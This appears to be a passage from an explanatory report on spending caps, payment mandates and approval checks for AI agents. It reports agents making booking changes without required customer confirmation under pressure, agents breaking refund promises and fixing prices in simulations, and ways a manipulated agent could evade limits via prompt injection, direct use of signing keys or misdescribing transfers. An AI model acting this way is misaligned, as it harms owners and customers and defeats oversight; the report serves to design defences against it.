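| AP2 mandate | Optional maximum per payment and total budget | Optional list of permitted payees | Optional, but AP2 recommends the shortest workable period |
| Card token under AP2 | The price of the approved order | The shop in the approved order | AP2 sets no fixed period |
| x402 alone | The seller's price | Any seller | No limit on how long the agent may keep buying |
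| AESP wallet | Maximum per payment, total budget and minimum balance | List of permitted recipients, with a review of first payments | Permitted time window |

None of these systems would have stopped the computing bills described earlier. The agent that spent $6,531 at Amazon Web Services started servers with an account key, without going through a checkout, and the charges came later. A payment mandate would have had nothing to check until the operator already owed the money, and refusing to pay then would not have cancelled the debt. Advertising works much the same way when the platform bills for clicks afterwards, so services like these need a limit in the account itself.

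### A cap that blocks ordinary purchases

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) tested how a spending cap affects an agent's purchases. They adapted the x402 exchange to ordinary money, using simulated payments modelled on UPI, India's instant payment system. The cap allowed $10 per request and $100 a day. They report that it reduced total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400, and that 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded.

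The success rate is easy to misread because it is a simple average of six tests, including two in which the agent presented a used or forged proof of payment that the system was supposed to reject. Even without the cap, the average was only 66.7%. The results for each test are more informative.

| Test | Spending without the cap | Spending with the cap | Requests that succeeded with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
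| Normal use | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 | 67% |
| Used proof of payment | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Forged proof of payment | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Proof used before it expired | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Repeated payment request | $50 | $50 | 100% |

Blocking normal requests accounted for $100 of the $150 saved. The agent tried to make 20 purchases at $10 each, and the budget ran out after ten. The saving also depends on how many requests the researchers chose to send. If they had sent 40 normal requests instead of 20, uncapped spending would have been $750, and the same cap would have saved 47%.

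The cap held at $100 in both tests that reached it, but the whole system ran on one computer with one payment record, so delays in counting could not cause overspending. The experiment also does not show whether the blocked purchases were worth making. Blocking the ten normal requests, at $10 each, cost the owner $50 in profit if each purchase would have brought in $15, but saved $100 if the agent was buying useless data.

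A lost confirmation can cause a double payment. When Uddin and colleagues' system was tested with repeated requests, it recognised the repeat in all ten attempts and returned the original proof of payment without charging again.

### Handing money to a second agent

An agent that shares its work with other agents may also need to share its budget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that deducts any money an agent gives another from the giver's budget. If an agent with $100 gives a second agent $30, it keeps $70. Together they can never spend more than $100, however many other agents they start. If the 121 agents in the earlier example had shared $100 this way, only 50 of them could have spent their $2.

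An early version of Concordat, 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts. An agent with $100 could give a second agent −$50, which left it with

**$100 − (−$50) = $150**

The first agent alone could now spend $150. The two budgets still added up to $100, so checking the total would not have revealed the fault. The same version also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which rejects negative and infinite amounts.

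Concordat counts tokens and tool calls itself but does not calculate their cost in dollars. The company using the library has to enter each dollar charge, and any charge the company omits is not deducted from the budget. Strictly dividing a budget can also leave money unused, as in the earlier example of 1,000 servers sharing an advertising budget.

AP2 does not yet address this problem. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current version does not include rules for this.

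### Why the limit should be outside the agent

An owner could write the limit into the agent's instructions. Sikaroudi tested how reliably an agent follows a written rule, using a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The agent had to get an explicit "yes" before it changed a booking. With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 always followed the rule. When the simulated customers pushed back once, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", Haiku made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 attempts. GPT-4.1, a much older model, did so in 13 of 50.

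With Concordat, the tools that change bookings are unavailable until the customer's latest message contains a yes. Agents restricted in this way made no unconfirmed changes, but this was guaranteed because the software and the experiment used the same test for a yes. The restriction had little effect on task completion. Haiku completed 105 of the 128 tasks with it and 112 without it, while GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

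An owner who checked only the finished bookings would have missed many of the violations. In its first run under pressure, Haiku made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and eight of those tasks received full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. The experiment covered one kind of work and two models, neither the strongest available. More capable models may resist this pressure better, but the effectiveness of a written rule would still depend on how they respond to it.

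AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product description. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires fixed code to check its payments. Text on a web page can't change the result when that code compares a $400 payment with a $100 limit.

The check must also be out of the agent's reach. Wang warns that the wallet's limits are worthless if the agent can use the signing key directly. The key, the limits and the running totals should be in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot alter. That part must read the actual payment, because an agent could describe a $5,000 transfer as a $5 one. Similarly, an agent that can reach the login details of Google's ad server may be able to change budgets without using the server's tools, if those details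 permit budget changes.

Checks outside the agent may still be run by the company that made it, because AP2 lets one company take on every role, including running the confirmation screen and the wallet. Fixed rules in code would still protect the customer from the model's mistakes, but one software fault could defeat several checks at once, much as RepricerExpress's fault defeated its minimum prices. Other risks include forged mandates and agents coerced into buying, both listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*.

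External checks can also miss unauthorized payments or stop legitimate ones. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorized payments while blocking or referring no more than 5% of legitimate ones, and has set out a method for testing these hypotheses. If a hijacked agent attempted 1,000 payments of $50 and the wallet blocked 90% of them, $5,000 would still get through unless a total budget ran out first.

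### Small payments and separate caps

A limit on each payment, like a maximum bid per click, doesn't restrict the number of payments. AP2's budget limit does so by capping the total of all payments under the same mandate. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could make at most ten payments of $100.

This requires a running total that includes money the agent has already committed. The payments platform Dakota counts a scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it is due. If an agent has $1,000 to spend this month and schedules a $700 payment for the 28th, it has $300 left for other payments.

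Separate caps create a similar problem. If an agent may pay each of three suppliers up to $500 a month, it can spend $1,500 in total. Adding a fourth supplier raises the total to $2,000, although nobody has changed a cap. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the total amount or the number of payments, before an owner can add a supplier. Replacing a supplier counts as an addition, because the new one starts with an unused allowance. The ceiling should be on the amount where possible, since a limit of 20 payments gives little protection if each payment can be large.

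Each of these solutions works within only one system. A company whose agents use a crypto wallet, a company card and an advertising account may have three separate spending totals. It could pay for all three from one account with a limited balance, but advertising bills that arrive later could still exceed it. The company would need to add up its commitments itself and set the three limits so that it can afford their sum.

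### Approval given by habit

Asking a person to approve every payment may be no safer than an automatic limit, because many owners would probably start approving requests without reading them. Suppose an agent asks about 50 purchases a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. Checking each request for 20 seconds would take the owner about 17 minutes a day, and a bad one would appear only about once every 20 days, usually after hundreds of good ones. Amazon's sellers stopped reading price alerts for much the same reason.

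Wang proposes asking the owner for approval less often. Routine payments go through automatically, while unusual ones, such as a first payment to a new recipient, wait for the owner. If this reduced the 50 requests to two a day, the owner could realistically look at both. But a bad payment that looks routine goes through unseen, so automatic payments need a total budget that the owner can afford to lose.

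If the agent writes the purchase summary that the customer sees, a manipulated agent can mislead them. AP2's confirmation screen uses an order that the shop has signed, so the agent cannot pass off $400 boots as $89 shoes. This protection is weaker when the customer approves a purchase in advance, because the agent drafts the limits. A customer who habitually approves "any shoes, up to $1,000" gives the agent far more room than the task needs. A shop that is unsure what the customer wanted can require them to return and confirm, but it has little reason to do so if the order is profitable.

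The approval also has to apply to a particular action. In Sikaroudi's airline experiment, the software looked for words such as "yes" and "yep", so it would have accepted "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use. A button that shows exactly what will change and the price would remove the ambiguity, though people could still click it without reading.

### Harm that money does not measure

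A spending cap would not stop some of the worst things an agent can do, because they cost little or even make money. On X, an agent can write an advertisement and promote it, and showing a false medical claim costs no more than showing a true one. The random shopping program bought a fake passport for $25. The agents in the vending machine simulations broke a promise to pay a refund and arranged to fix prices, and both actions increased their balance.

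Limits on what an agent can do are more useful here than limits on how much it can spend. An AP2 mandate can list permitted shops and products, which would have excluded the passport. Wang's wallet can restrict the types of transaction, and an advertising platform could let an agent write advertisements but require a person to publish them. AP2's description of the worst-case "financial and logical impacts" of a manipulated agent as "strictly bounded" is too strong. The bounds cover only what somebody thought to put in the mandate, and a list of permitted shops does not stop an agent from revealing a customer's address or insulting a supplier.

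Narrow permissions also remove some of the benefit of using an agent. An agent that can buy only from three approved shops will miss a better price at a fourth. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues for expanding the range of actions that owners can safely delegate, which Gong calls bounded autonomy. By that standard, an agent that buys office paper from a fixed list can work alone, because the worst outcome is a wasted budget and too much paper, but an agent that publishes health advertisements needs a person to read each one, even if its budget is only $10 a day.
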